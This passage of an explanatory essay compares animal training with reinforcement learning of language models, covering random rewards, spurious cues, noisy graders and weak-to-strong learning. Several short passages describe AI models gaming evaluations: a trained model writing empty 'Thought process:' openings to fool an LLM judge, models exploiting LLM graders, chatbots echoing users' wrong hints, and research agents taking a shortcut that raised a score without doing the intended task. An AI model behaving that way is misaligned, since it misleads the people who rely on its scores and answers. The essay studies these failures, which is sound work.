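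To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance, random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This is fairly strong evidence that random rewards are not a general way to improve reasoning, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect, because the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways. For example, many had long decimal answers, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close ones.

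Some of the original gain may also have come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better without the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

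Later work supports both sides. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although it almost never wrote code. Chen and colleagues got gains from random rewards in a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers. They present this as evidence against memorisation, but also report that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

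Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit from random rewards because these do less damage when most answers are correct. They calculate the expected damage as $n(G-n)/G$ when $n$ of $G$ answers are correct. With 16 answers, that is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, and it always equals the full useful signal that correct rewards would have given. The formula therefore explains why random rewards would harm a strong model less, but not why they would improve it.

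Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the learner's role more directly. They trained two versions of an OLMo model on the same answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. The earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy and the later one at 13.5%.

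| Version that wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the difference must come from the learner. Because the problems were new, memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Mao and colleagues emphasise their best runs, including one that reached 80%, but picking the best of 16 runs by test score means using the correct answers to choose, so the average is a fairer measure of what random rewards can do.

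They also replaced the questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they made the whole prompt random, no run scored above 23%. This suggests the prompt has to bring out mathematical behaviour before random updates can strengthen it.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Memorisation probably explains a good part of the MATH-500 result, since the gains from random and wrong rewards were small on a competition held after the models' training data ended, but it cannot easily explain the OLMo result. In the 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues themselves describe large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

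### A pretrained habit and an instinct

The pigs drifted into rooting even though carrying the coins still earned food and rooting delayed it. A language model trained with random rewards loses no reward by writing code, so the random-reward experiments do not show a pretrained habit overcoming a reward. A test closer to the pigs' case would need a model whose habit lowers its reward.

Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model. It wrote code in 92% of its answers, but was right only 40% of the time with code and 62% without. When they rewarded correct answers, it wrote less code. Switching from code to ordinary language accounted for about 94% of its improvement, averaged over the rewards that changed its approach. Unlike the pigs, the model gave up a strong habit that was reducing its reward, as standard RL predicts.

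An uninformative reward may leave a bad habit in place. A version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers, and answers with code tended to be less accurate. Rewarding the model for putting an answer in a box, or for particular wrong answers, made it perform worse. When Shao and colleagues withheld those rewards from any answer containing Python, the model improved by 8.9 points with the first reward and 5.5 with the second. This resembles a trainer choosing an object that doesn't prompt a pig to root, though the trainer changes the task rather than the criterion for reward.

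Some RL methods do include a pull towards earlier behaviour, because developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. If $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model starts with a 90% chance of following a habit that earns nothing and a 10% chance of taking an action that earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses the rewarded action only 23% of the time. Like the pigeon in Dayan and colleagues' model, it keeps missing reward it could earn. Doubling the reward raises the share of rewarded actions to 45%, whereas making the pigs hungrier made them root more. Developers can also weaken or remove the penalty, and Chen and colleagues' runs had none.

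The Brelands' broader complaint applies better to language models than instinctive drift does. They blamed their failures on three assumptions from psychology: that an animal starts training as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be attached to any signal about equally easily. Psychologists had tested these ideas mostly on white rats and pigeons. Similarly, by 2025 many RL researchers were drawing conclusions about language models mainly from Qwen. Shao and colleagues recommended testing new rewards on several model families and comparing the results with those from random rewards.

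## Detection dogs that learned the wrong smell, and rats trained on imperfect labels

The Brelands could see that training had gone wrong when a pig rooted at a coin. A detection dog's trainer often has no such warning, because the trainer cannot smell what the dog smells. The trainer rewards the dog for picking out samples labelled "cancer" or "explosive", and if another odour accompanies the label, the dog may learn that odour instead. The odour is then a spurious cue, a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but is not what the trainer meant to teach.

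### Six dogs and one hospital

*A Lesson in Standardization* (Guest, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happened at Medical Detection Dogs, a British charity that was training six dogs to recognise prostate cancer from urine. Each dog sniffed a row or carousel of samples and had to sit and stare at any from a man with cancer, which earned it a click and then food or play. It had to pass over the controls, which came from people without the disease.

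All the cancer samples came from Milton Keynes University Hospital. The hospital could not supply enough controls at first, so the charity collected 215 from healthy volunteers at its own events. Over about ten weeks, the dogs practised on these controls and on 21 cancer samples. Each dog smelled each cancer sample about 15 times.

Sensitivity is the share of true targets that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of controls that it ignores. Both matter, since a dog that alerted to everything would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The six dogs averaged 93.5% sensitivity and 87.9% specificity.

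Every cancer sample had come from the hospital and every control from somewhere else. A dog could therefore have scored 100% on both measures by recognising hospital samples, without detecting cancer.

The charity then added 79 controls from healthy staff, relatives and friends at the same hospital. Average specificity fell to 67.3%, and one dog, Martha, dropped to 43%. The false alerts were concentrated on the new controls, so specificity on those alone must have been even lower than the average, which still included the old controls. Unfamiliarity was an unlikely cause, because the trainers had been introducing new samples all along.

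### Seven probe samples

Guest and colleagues compared how the two sites handled urine samples from collection to delivery. Hospital staff told them that the gloves, the disinfectant and the time in the cool box were the same. The remaining differences were where the empty pots were kept before use, where people gave the urine, and who processed it. In the training samples, these three had always changed together.

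To separate them, the team recruited five volunteers without cancer, two of whom gave two samples each. Any alert to these seven samples was therefore a mistake.

| Number of samples | Pot stored at | Urine collected at | Processing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital's |
| 2 | Charity | Hospital | Hospital's |
| 1 | Hospital | Hospital | Charity's |
| 1 | Charity | Hospital | Charity's |
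| 1 | Hospital | Elsewhere | Hospital's |

The trainers mixed these samples in with ordinary ones and presented each between 11 and 91 times. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = d + b_1 x_{\text{pot}} + b_2 x_{\text{collection}} + b_3 x_{\text{processing}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a dog correctly ignores the sample, and $d$ is a constant for each dog. Each $x$ is 0 if the hospital was responsible for that step and 1 if it was not. The odds ratio $e^{b}$ is the factor by which changing $x$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of a correct response.

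The odds ratio for processing was 4.32 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 9.21). At that ratio, a dog that ignored 60% of the controls processed by the hospital (odds of 1.5 to 1) would ignore about 87% of those processed by the charity (about 6.5 to 1). Pot storage had a smaller effect, with an odds ratio of 2.11, and collection site had no clear effect.

Because of the regression result, the team went back to watch staff process the samples. Both sites tested fresh urine with a chemical stick. Hospital staff dipped the stick into the pot, while the charity's staff poured a little urine onto the stick. Only the hospital's pots therefore held urine that had touched a stick, and the stick's odour had probably helped the dogs tell the two groups apart.

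The evidence supports no more than "probably". Only two of the seven samples had gone through the charity's processing, and they came from two people who gave no other sample. The paired samples from two women differed only in the pot. The regression allowed for differences between dogs but not between donors, so it treated repeated sniffs of one person's urine as separate evidence. The interval around 4.32 is therefore likely to be too narrow. In the study's favour, all six dogs did better with the charity's processing. Splitting one person's urine in two and dipping a stick into one half would have tested the stick's effect directly.

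### Retraining

The charity changed the procedure so that staff poured urine onto the stick for every sample. It also introduced harder control samples from men at the same clinic whose problems had turned out not to be cancer. The remaining dogs then trained intensively, each receiving 664 to 1,016 presentations of control samples and 196 to 376 of cancer samples.

Three of the six dogs never recovered, although the paper is inconsistent about which dogs the charity dropped and when. According to the text, Kiwi and Martha failed before the retraining and Kim failed during it. The results table marks only Martha as rejected and gives retraining scores for the other five, including a sensitivity of 57.1% for Kiwi and a sensitivity of 83.3% and specificity of 71.9% for Kim.

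Kim's failure is odd because she had relied on the spurious cue less than most. She ignored 83% of the probe samples with hospital processing and 90% of those with the charity's processing, compared with 27% and 83% for Martha. Learning the wrong smell may not have been the only problem. Guest and colleagues also mention faulty searching and behavioural problems, and note that trainers often find it easier to start again with a new dog.

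The successful dogs' scores also need some caution, because they come from training sessions in which 143 of the 360 samples were already familiar, and the dogs may have remembered them.

### Dogs that remembered the donors

Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues (2014) had already run into this in *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection*. They took all their prostate samples from one hospital under one protocol, which removed the problem of mixed sources. Each line-up had one cancer sample and, in the final tests, three controls. Two of the ten dogs learned to choose correctly. The better one, a Labrador, was right in 80% of its last 30 practice runs, and the team was convinced it could smell cancer.

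The Labrador then faced samples from people it had never encountered. It chose correctly in 2 of 15 line-ups and, after eight more months of training, in 2 of 16. The other dog got 4 of 16. Guessing would be right one time in four. The dogs had most likely memorised individual donors, at least 12 in the Labrador's case. The team had expected there to be too many training samples for the dogs to memorise.

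The second dog's specificity in the final test was 75%, which is what a dog would average by picking one of the four samples at random. A dog that picks only one sample always leaves at least two of the three controls alone, so even random choices might look respectable in a summary.

Medical detection dogs trained on a small set of well-matched samples are therefore more likely to memorise individual people, but adding samples from elsewhere can teach them to recognise where a sample came from. Guest and colleagues recommend using matched samples from one clinic where possible, and otherwise collecting both cancer samples and controls from several sources, so that no source predicts the answer.

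### Pens, bags and unfamiliar boxes

Working dogs also learn spurious cues. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) tested 56 American teams of handlers and explosives dogs against a national standard, which requires a team to find 90% of the explosives with a false alert rate below 10%. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day met the standard. The best team found 88%, with a false alert rate of 6%.

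The dogs alerted to Sharpie pens and anti-static bags more often than to the other planted distractions. Trainers commonly use Sharpies to label containers and anti-static bags to store explosives, so both smells may have accompanied the reward for years. The remedy is to train with matched blanks, which are prepared with the same bags, labels and gloves but contain no explosive.

Dogs may also treat novelty as a cue. *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that some handlers from the same trials suspected their dogs alerted to unfamiliar objects because anything unusual in training had usually led to a reward. This is only their guess, but it would be easy to test by planting unfamiliar objects that never contain a target.

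### What the handler knows

A dog may also respond to cues from a person. The standard example of an animal doing this is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to count but was responding to tiny movements by the people watching.

Testers guard against this by controlling who knows where the target is. In a single-blind test, the handler does not know, but someone else present does. In a double-blind test, nobody who could influence the dog knows. A blank trial contains no target, and the correct response is to search everything without alerting. Without blanks, a dog can learn that every search has a target and alert to the most promising sample.

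Blinding makes it harder to reward the dog correctly. *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* (2025) notes that trainers customarily know where the target is during training. In the double-blind sessions of *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection* (2025), the dog earned a reward whatever it chose. Elliker and colleagues also rewarded every choice in their first test, but worried that rewarding wrong choices might make a dog abandon a good strategy. In the Labrador's second test, a referee elsewhere had the answers and told the handler over a speakerphone whether each choice was right. The dog could earn food only for correct choices, and nobody in the building could give the answer away beforehand.

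Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer tested how a handler's false belief affects a search in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011). Eighteen police drug and explosives teams each made eight searches in a church that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers told the handlers that each room might hold up to three targets, and that red paper marked a target's location in two of the rooms. They also hid sausages and tennis balls as decoys (UC Davis, 2011).

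The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong. In rooms with paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, including the decoys. But the average number of alerts did not differ between conditions, so the paper mainly affected where handlers reported alerts. The observers recorded the handlers' calls rather than the dogs' behavior, so some dogs may have responded to their handlers, and some handlers may have seen alerts that never happened.

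*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) tested a milder and more realistic difference in what handlers knew. Its 59 teams searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. Half the handlers knew beforehand that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, but not where they were. The other handlers didn't know how many there were.

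In the empty area, 40% of professional teams and 51% of hobby teams gave a false alert, and knowing the number of targets made no significant difference. Of the eight informed hobby handlers who had already found both targets, two called a third. Hobby handlers who didn't know the number searched the empty area for about 69 seconds longer than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often.

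In a second experiment, accuracy was similar whether the judge watched the search or faced the wall. But the judge was a researcher who knew about unintentional cues, and less careful judges might give more of them. The results do not contradict Lit and colleagues, because knowing how many targets exist gives a handler no reason to favour a particular place. Knowing where a target is likely to be can invalidate even a test designed to be double-blind. In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula of Vipera berus* (2026), a handler who knew of earlier snake surveys unintentionally steered the dog to the right site.

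DeChant and colleagues also found that when dogs missed a target, they had sniffed it for longer than a comparable spot, by 3 seconds in hobby teams and nearly 10 seconds in professional ones. In some of these misses, the dog may have smelled the target but not alerted clearly, or the handler may have misread the dog.

Language models can follow a person's expectations too. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots answered factual questions less accurately when the user suggested a wrong answer. An evaluator testing what a model can work out by itself should leave such hints out of the prompt.

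### Tuberculosis rats

The prostate dogs learned the wrong smell even though their labels were correct. APOPO, a Belgian organisation best known for training African giant pouched rats to find landmines, also trains them in Tanzania to smell tuberculosis in sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. Unlike the dogs, these rats are trained with many wrong labels.

Local clinics first check the sputum for bacteria under a microscope. This test is cheap and rarely produces a false positive, but it misses many patients. The clinics then send the samples to APOPO, where technicians heat them to kill the bacteria and place them under ten holes in the floor of a long cage. A rat flags a sample by holding its nose over the hole for several seconds. It gets food only if the clinic found bacteria in that sample, so it gets nothing for flagging a sample from a tuberculosis patient the clinic missed.

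*Using giant African pouched rats to detect tuberculosis in human sputum samples* (Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues, 2011) reports that clinics found tuberculosis in 1,671 of 12,329 patients during 2010. APOPO's technicians then re-examined under the microscope the clinic-negative samples that at least two rats had flagged, along with the same patients' other samples. They found bacteria in 716 more patients, which raised the number of detected cases by 42.8%. These patients were 15% to 19% of the clinic-negative patients the rats had flagged, depending on which of the paper's two totals for that group is right.

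Rechecking any large set of samples might find some missed cases, even if rats had not selected them. Mahoney and colleagues argued that the increase was too big for rechecking alone to explain, but in 2010 the technicians did not recheck a comparable set of samples that the rats had ignored. A second microscopy is also a weak check, because it can miss the same faint infections as the first.

### Did the rats beat the microscope?

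*Pouched Rats' Detection of Tuberculosis in Human Sputum* (Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues, 2012) was a smaller study with a stronger check. The researchers grew bacteria from 910 samples and identified them genetically. Clinic microscopy had found 47 of the 81 infected patients. Ten rats found 66, with a sample counted as positive if at least two of them flagged it.

This came with false alarms. The table shows how the results for single samples change with the number of rats that must agree.

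| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 rats | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| At least 2 | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| At least 7 | 65.1% | 93.3% |
| All 10 | 53.5% | 98.1% |
| Clinic microscopy | 66.7% | 98.7% |

No setting beats the microscope on both measures. When all ten rats must agree, they produce about as few false alarms as the microscope but find fewer infected samples. The rats are useful because they are fast and a better test can sort out their false alarms. A rat can check 100 samples in 20 minutes, while a technician needs about four days. Since 2007, this kind of second screening has found more than 29,000 patients whom clinics had missed, according to *Machine Learning for Prediction of Tuberculosis Detection* (2024).

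Some of the rats' false alarms may have been real infections. Mahoney and colleagues used GeneXpert, an automated genetic test, to retest 60 samples that at least six rats had flagged but the main check had classed as negative, along with 100 randomly chosen samples that the rats had ignored. The test found tuberculosis in 18 of the 60 flagged samples and 7 of the 100 ignored ones. The higher rate among the flagged samples supports the rats' choices, and this is close to the comparison that the 2010 study lacked.

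Doctors' later decisions are a weaker sign. Soka, Mwimanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Use of trained African giant pouched rats as a predictor*, report that doctors diagnosed and treated lung tuberculosis in 12% of patients the rats had flagged and 9% of those the rats had not.

### What unrewarded finds might teach

A rat can find infections that its trainers missed because the trainers' labels, though they missed many infections, included few false positives. In the 2012 study, the clinics had labelled 86 of 129 infected samples positive, but only 10 of 781 uninfected ones. A rat would therefore have earned food about two times in three for flagging an infected sample, and about one time in 80 for flagging an uninfected one. As long as the missed infections smell like the recognised ones, the smell of tuberculosis is still by far the best guide to food.

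But infections that the microscope misses often contain fewer bacteria and may smell fainter. If a rat can smell the difference, it can learn that faint traces rarely bring food and may stop flagging them. The reward would then train the rat to miss the same infections as the microscope.

*Using giant african pouched rats to detect human tuberculosis* (Poling, Mahoney and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that shows how much the choice of rewarded samples matters. Five rats trained on the usual mixture, and five trained only on positive samples with few bacteria. In a test on samples with fairly low counts, the rats trained on the usual mixture found 55% and the others found 82.8%, with about the same specificity. APOPO could not get enough low-count positive samples to train every rat this way.

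In *Reproducibility of African giant pouched rats detecting Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, Ellis, Mulder and colleagues (2017) report a hint that missing rewards do some harm. They presented each sample to each rat twice, and 21 of 22 rats were more consistent on clinic-positive samples. They suggest this may be partly because only those samples earned food. But clinic-positive samples also tend to contain more bacteria, which could explain the difference without any effect of reward. An experiment could settle the question by using a genetic test to identify infections the clinic missed, then rewarding only half the rats for detecting them.

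The rats could also be responding to something else that accompanies illness, as the dogs responded to the test stick. Poling and colleagues describe a test of this in which researchers added cultured bacteria to uninfected sputum. The rats flagged 50% of the samples with tuberculosis bacteria, and 83% when the cultures were 11 to 30 days old. They did not respond to samples with other microbes. This is good evidence that the rats use a smell produced by the bacteria themselves. They still did better on naturally infected sputum, so other odours from the patient probably help.

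### Graders that make random mistakes

A grader in RL makes the same two kinds of error as a clinic. It can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and a language model gets a fraction $p$ of its attempts right. The average reward is $f + p(t-f)$, so a right answer scores on average

$$t - [f + p(t-f)] = (1-p)(t-f)$$

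above the group's average, and a wrong answer scores $p(t-f)$ below it. With a perfect grader, these would be $1-p$ and $p$. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by $t-f$. As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, training still pushes the right way on average, only less strongly. For clinic microscopy, $t-f$ is about 0.65.

Rad and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Rate or Fate?* and tested it on programming problems with artificial errors. The boundary between improving and getting worse was at $t=f$, as the theory predicts.

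This helps explain why some models learn well despite very bad graders. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards while training a Qwen model on maths, which makes $t-f$ only 0.2. Its score still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% under correct rewards. Qwen models also improved with random rewards, so this single result is limited evidence.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) challenges the optimistic view. A recheck found that many of the supposedly wrong answers used to train models in some earlier experiments were right. Models trained on answers that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on maths than those trained on clean data. Human labelling mistakes in a database task lowered performance by 5–12%. A wrong answer key can do more harm than random reversals because it rewards the same mistake every time.

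### Graders that make the same mistake every time

The calculation above assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Suppose instead that a grader accepts 90% of right answers, 5% of ordinary wrong ones, and every answer that uses a certain trick. If the model uses the trick once in 1,000 attempts, the trick hardly affects the grader's measured accuracy. But it earns a reward of 1 every time, while a right answer earns 0.9 on average, so with enough training the trick will replace right answers.

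*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports real tricks of this kind. Language models that judge answers against a reference often accepted a "solution" that was only a colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. In one training run, the model being trained ended up writing little except such openings. The judge had probably learned that they accompany good solutions, as the test stick's smell accompanied cancer. Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge on 20,000 such openings labeled "wrong", for the same purpose that explosives trainers use matched blanks, and it became much harder to fool.

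False rejections can also teach a spurious cue. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly eight times, writing the answer four times as 0.5 and four times as 1/2, and the checking program accepts only 0.5. The fractions score below the average reward of 0.5, so training makes them less likely even though they are correct. A rat that flags a missed infection at least gets the same result as one that flags an uninfected sample, whereas the model is pushed away from a right answer.

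Huang and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based graders often reject correct maths answers written in an unexpected format, and that this does more damage as the model being trained improves. Graders built on language models recognised more of those answers in a fixed test, but the models in training learned to exploit these graders. A grader that scored higher on existing answers was therefore not necessarily better during RL.

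In *TinyV* (2025), Xu and colleagues tried a compromise that resembles APOPO's second screening. They kept the rule-based program and added a small language model to look for right answers among those the program rejected. They reported false rejections for more than 38% of responses in one maths dataset, and success rates up to 10% higher with the second check.

### Learners that do better than their teachers

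Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a capable model learns from a weaker one's labels and ends up doing better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2023. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If a teacher scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student would score 90% if trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level model, and much less when it learned which chatbot answers people prefer.

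The student does well when it already has a concept that roughly matches the labels, just as a rat can already smell what the microscope is used to detect. It does badly if it learns to imitate the teacher's mistakes. Goel and colleagues (2025) found larger gains when teacher and student tended to make different mistakes, so a model from the same family may be a poor choice of teacher.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a way to train a model without labels from a teacher. The method searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On three tasks, including checking maths solutions, this matched training on correct labels and beat training on labels from paid workers. It failed when the desired rule was arbitrary, such as preferring poems that mention the sun, because nothing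 in the examples indicated that rule.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a student on weak labels. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap after a week of work on existing methods, and the agents raised this to 97%. But their best method recovered only 47% on a coding task and gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Some of the agents found shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it told the student to ignore the teacher and choose that answer. This raised the score without showing anything about learning from weak labels.

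### Finding a spurious cue in an artificial agent

AI models can also learn to recognize the source of their data, as the dogs did. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of the disease. The network did worse on X-rays from a third system. A similar network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly, which means it could partly predict pneumonia from the hospital system instead of from signs of the disease.

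RL agents can make the same kind of mistake. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in as few as 2% of training levels made this much less common.

Both teams exposed the problem by testing on cases where either the suspected cue or the target was present without the other. Guest and colleagues needed volunteers to provide such cases, and their seven samples covered five of the eight possible combinations of pot, collection and processing. Engineers can usually generate every combination. To test a judge, for example, they could write right and wrong answers in long and short versions, each with and without a confident opening. That makes eight kinds of answer, and they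 could easily produce hundreds of each. If long wrong answers score higher than short wrong ones, length is influencing the judge.

Such a test covers only the cues somebody thought to include. Data from a different source can reveal a problem nobody suspected, as the hospital controls did, but only if the new source lacks the cue. If the charity had taken its cancer samples and controls for the next test from another hospital where staff dipped the sticks for patients and poured for volunteers, the dogs would have kept their high scores.

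## Guide dogs, staged training and the dogs that fail

A dog in the prostate cancer trials missed a reward when it answered wrongly, but a guide dog's mistake can put a blind person in front of a car. Schools therefore spend about two years preparing each guide dog, and they release many dogs before graduation. A graduate's skill reflects both its training and the school's choice of dog, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

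### From litter to partnership

Guide Dogs, a British charity, breeds around 1,300 puppies a year. *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) divides the charity's programme into five stages.

| Stage | Usual age | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding | Up to 8 weeks | The charity breeds most of its own dogs and gets the puppies used to people |
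| Puppy walking | 8 weeks to 12–14 months | The puppy lives with a volunteer |
| Early training | From about 14 months | Trainers teach basic guiding |
| Advanced training | From about 18 months | Trainers teach harder guiding skills |
| Partnership training | From about 20 months | The dog and its new owner learn to work together |

The charity's own current account, *Training with a guide dog*, lists only three stages before matching, but the sequence is much the same. In formal training, a dog learns 37 behaviours in small steps, with a clicker or the word "Yep!" as the marker. To teach a dog to ignore cats or food, for example, trainers start with an easy distraction some distance away and reward the dog for walking past. They then bring the distraction closer or choose a more tempting one.

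*An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* followed 1,401 of the charity's dogs, all born within about 13 months of each other. On average, they entered formal training at 14.4 months, and the successful ones qualified at 22.0 months. Dogs that the charity withdrew for behaviour left at 17.0 months on average, which means many failures came early in formal training.

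### Kerbs and branches

A guide dog stops at every kerb so that its handler knows where the road begins. *Focus on the Phases* (2023), from the American school Guide Dogs for the Blind, describes a second phase of training that starts in quiet areas with well-defined kerbs. Busier streets, lifts and escalators come later.

The new handler then has to keep the behaviour going. Pilot Dogs' *Positive Reinforcement* (2023), a lecture from another American school, tells handlers to give the dog food at every kerb at first. Once the dog stops reliably, they reward it at about half the kerbs on a route, chosen unpredictably so that it doesn't learn where to expect food. When the pair goes home, the handler goes back to rewarding the dog at every kerb, because streets the handler knows are new to the dog. The handler must also bring the food straight to the dog's mouth. Otherwise the dog curls round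 to get it, and the pair may no longer be facing straight across the road.

Overhead obstacles are harder to teach, because a branch at the height of a person's face does not block the dog. According to Guiding Eyes for the Blind's *Naturally Occurring Barriers* (2023), dogs do not naturally look up while working. The handler points out each branch on a familiar route and teaches the dog to go round it or to stop so that the person can duck. If the handler hits the branch, the pair repeats the approach until the dog avoids it. Pilot Dogs' *Navigating Obstacles* (2023) recommends going back at least five steps. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* tells handlers not to repeat the approach to a missed kerb on the far side of a road, because they would have to back into the traffic.

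According to Guiding Eyes for the Blind, dogs with very tall handlers begin to notice overhead obstacles in general, because these handlers hit more of them. Another dog, which had walked around a low branch for years, kept doing so after the town cut the branch down. It had apparently learned to avoid the place rather than the branch, much as the cancer dogs learned the test stick. Practice in varied places makes this less likely, because location stops predicting the reward. These are trainers' observations, though, and the manuals give no data.

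A dog can also lose a skill from lack of use. Pedestrians often step aside for a guide dog, and Pilot Dogs warns that the dog may then stop steering around them.

The Seeing Eye's *Stage 3* (2024) describes four months of training in which each instructor works with seven to nine dogs. Halfway through, the instructor walks blindfolded with each dog while a manager follows for safety. The instructor wears the blindfold to avoid unconsciously showing the dog what to do. A second blindfold test, on a more complicated route, comes at the start of the fourth month.

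### Refusing an unsafe command

At a road, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it seems safe. If a car is coming, the dog must stay where it is despite the command. Schools call this intelligent disobedience.

Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes how trainers teach dogs to refuse unsafe commands once they have mastered the basics. The trainers stage a hazard, such as a car reversing unexpectedly, and give the command anyway. If the dog refuses, they praise and reward it. Later exercises add faster vehicles, unpredictable noise and several distractions at once. *Intelligent Disobedience*, in the dog owners' magazine *Whole Dog Journal*, reports that trainers 20 or 30 years ago taught the same thing by walking dogs into moving cars, and that many dogs dropped out.

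The Israeli school describes the dog as thinking and evaluating danger. In Guide Dogs' simpler account, an approaching vehicle becomes a cue to stop, and the dog only has to learn that this cue overrides "forward". Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) states that dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles are, so handlers can never count on a correct response.

A dog that refused every command would pass every staged hazard, but it would be useless as a guide. Pilot Dogs therefore keeps the refusal narrow with a drill that handlers practise about once per walk:

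1. At a quiet side road, the handler waits for a car approaching on the near side.
2. Just before it passes, the handler says "forward" without the usual hand signal, which might make the driver stop.
3. If the dog stays put, it gets gentle praise. If it starts to move, the handler holds it back and says "No, watch!"
4. Once the road is clear, the handler says "forward" again, this time with the hand signal, and they cross.

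The handler must never step into the road to test the dog's response to cars on the far side. If the dog begins to "stick" at kerbs, the handler stops the drill for a few days. Too much practice would be expected to cause sticking. If the handler stages a refusal at one of a walk's eight crossings, moving on the first "forward" is right at the other seven. If the handler stages refusals at six, a dog that ignores the cars and always stays put on the first "forward" is right at those six.

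The drill may also contain a spurious cue, because the handler gives the hand signal only with the real command. A dog could learn to stay whenever the signal is missing, whether or not a car is coming. A handler could check for this by occasionally leaving out the signal when the road is clear.

Handlers can also train the refusal away by accident. If they step off the kerb as they say "forward", or pull the dog into the road, the dog learns that they want an instant response.

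Owners highly value a dog's refusal to obey a command, but only when it refuses for safety. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 British owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day*, and the owners praised safe behaviour in traffic most. One described a dog that twice refused to go forward because a car was indicating. But owners disliked it when a confident dog ignored their commands and chose the route itself.

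### What the failure rates count

The usual failure rates come from reviews such as *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* (Bray, Otto and colleagues, 2021), which estimates that training programmes release 50–70% of assistance dogs, and up to 80% of those from shelters. The British records give different figures, partly because they cover different dogs. *Application of Survival Analysis and Multistate Modeling to Understand Animal Behavior* (Asher, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) followed dogs through training and work. Caron-Lormier's team studied only qualified dogs, first excluding those withdrawn for health reasons and then including them, in *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* (2016).

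| Dogs counted | Result | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance dogs in training (Bray and colleagues) | 50–70% released | Covers dogs for several kinds of disability |
| 10,968 dogs in the British programme (Asher and colleagues) | About 60% qualified | Leaves out withdrawals for health or owners' reasons |
| 7,770 qualified British dogs (Caron-Lormier and colleagues) | 17% withdrawn for behaviour, 83% retired | Leaves out withdrawals for health |
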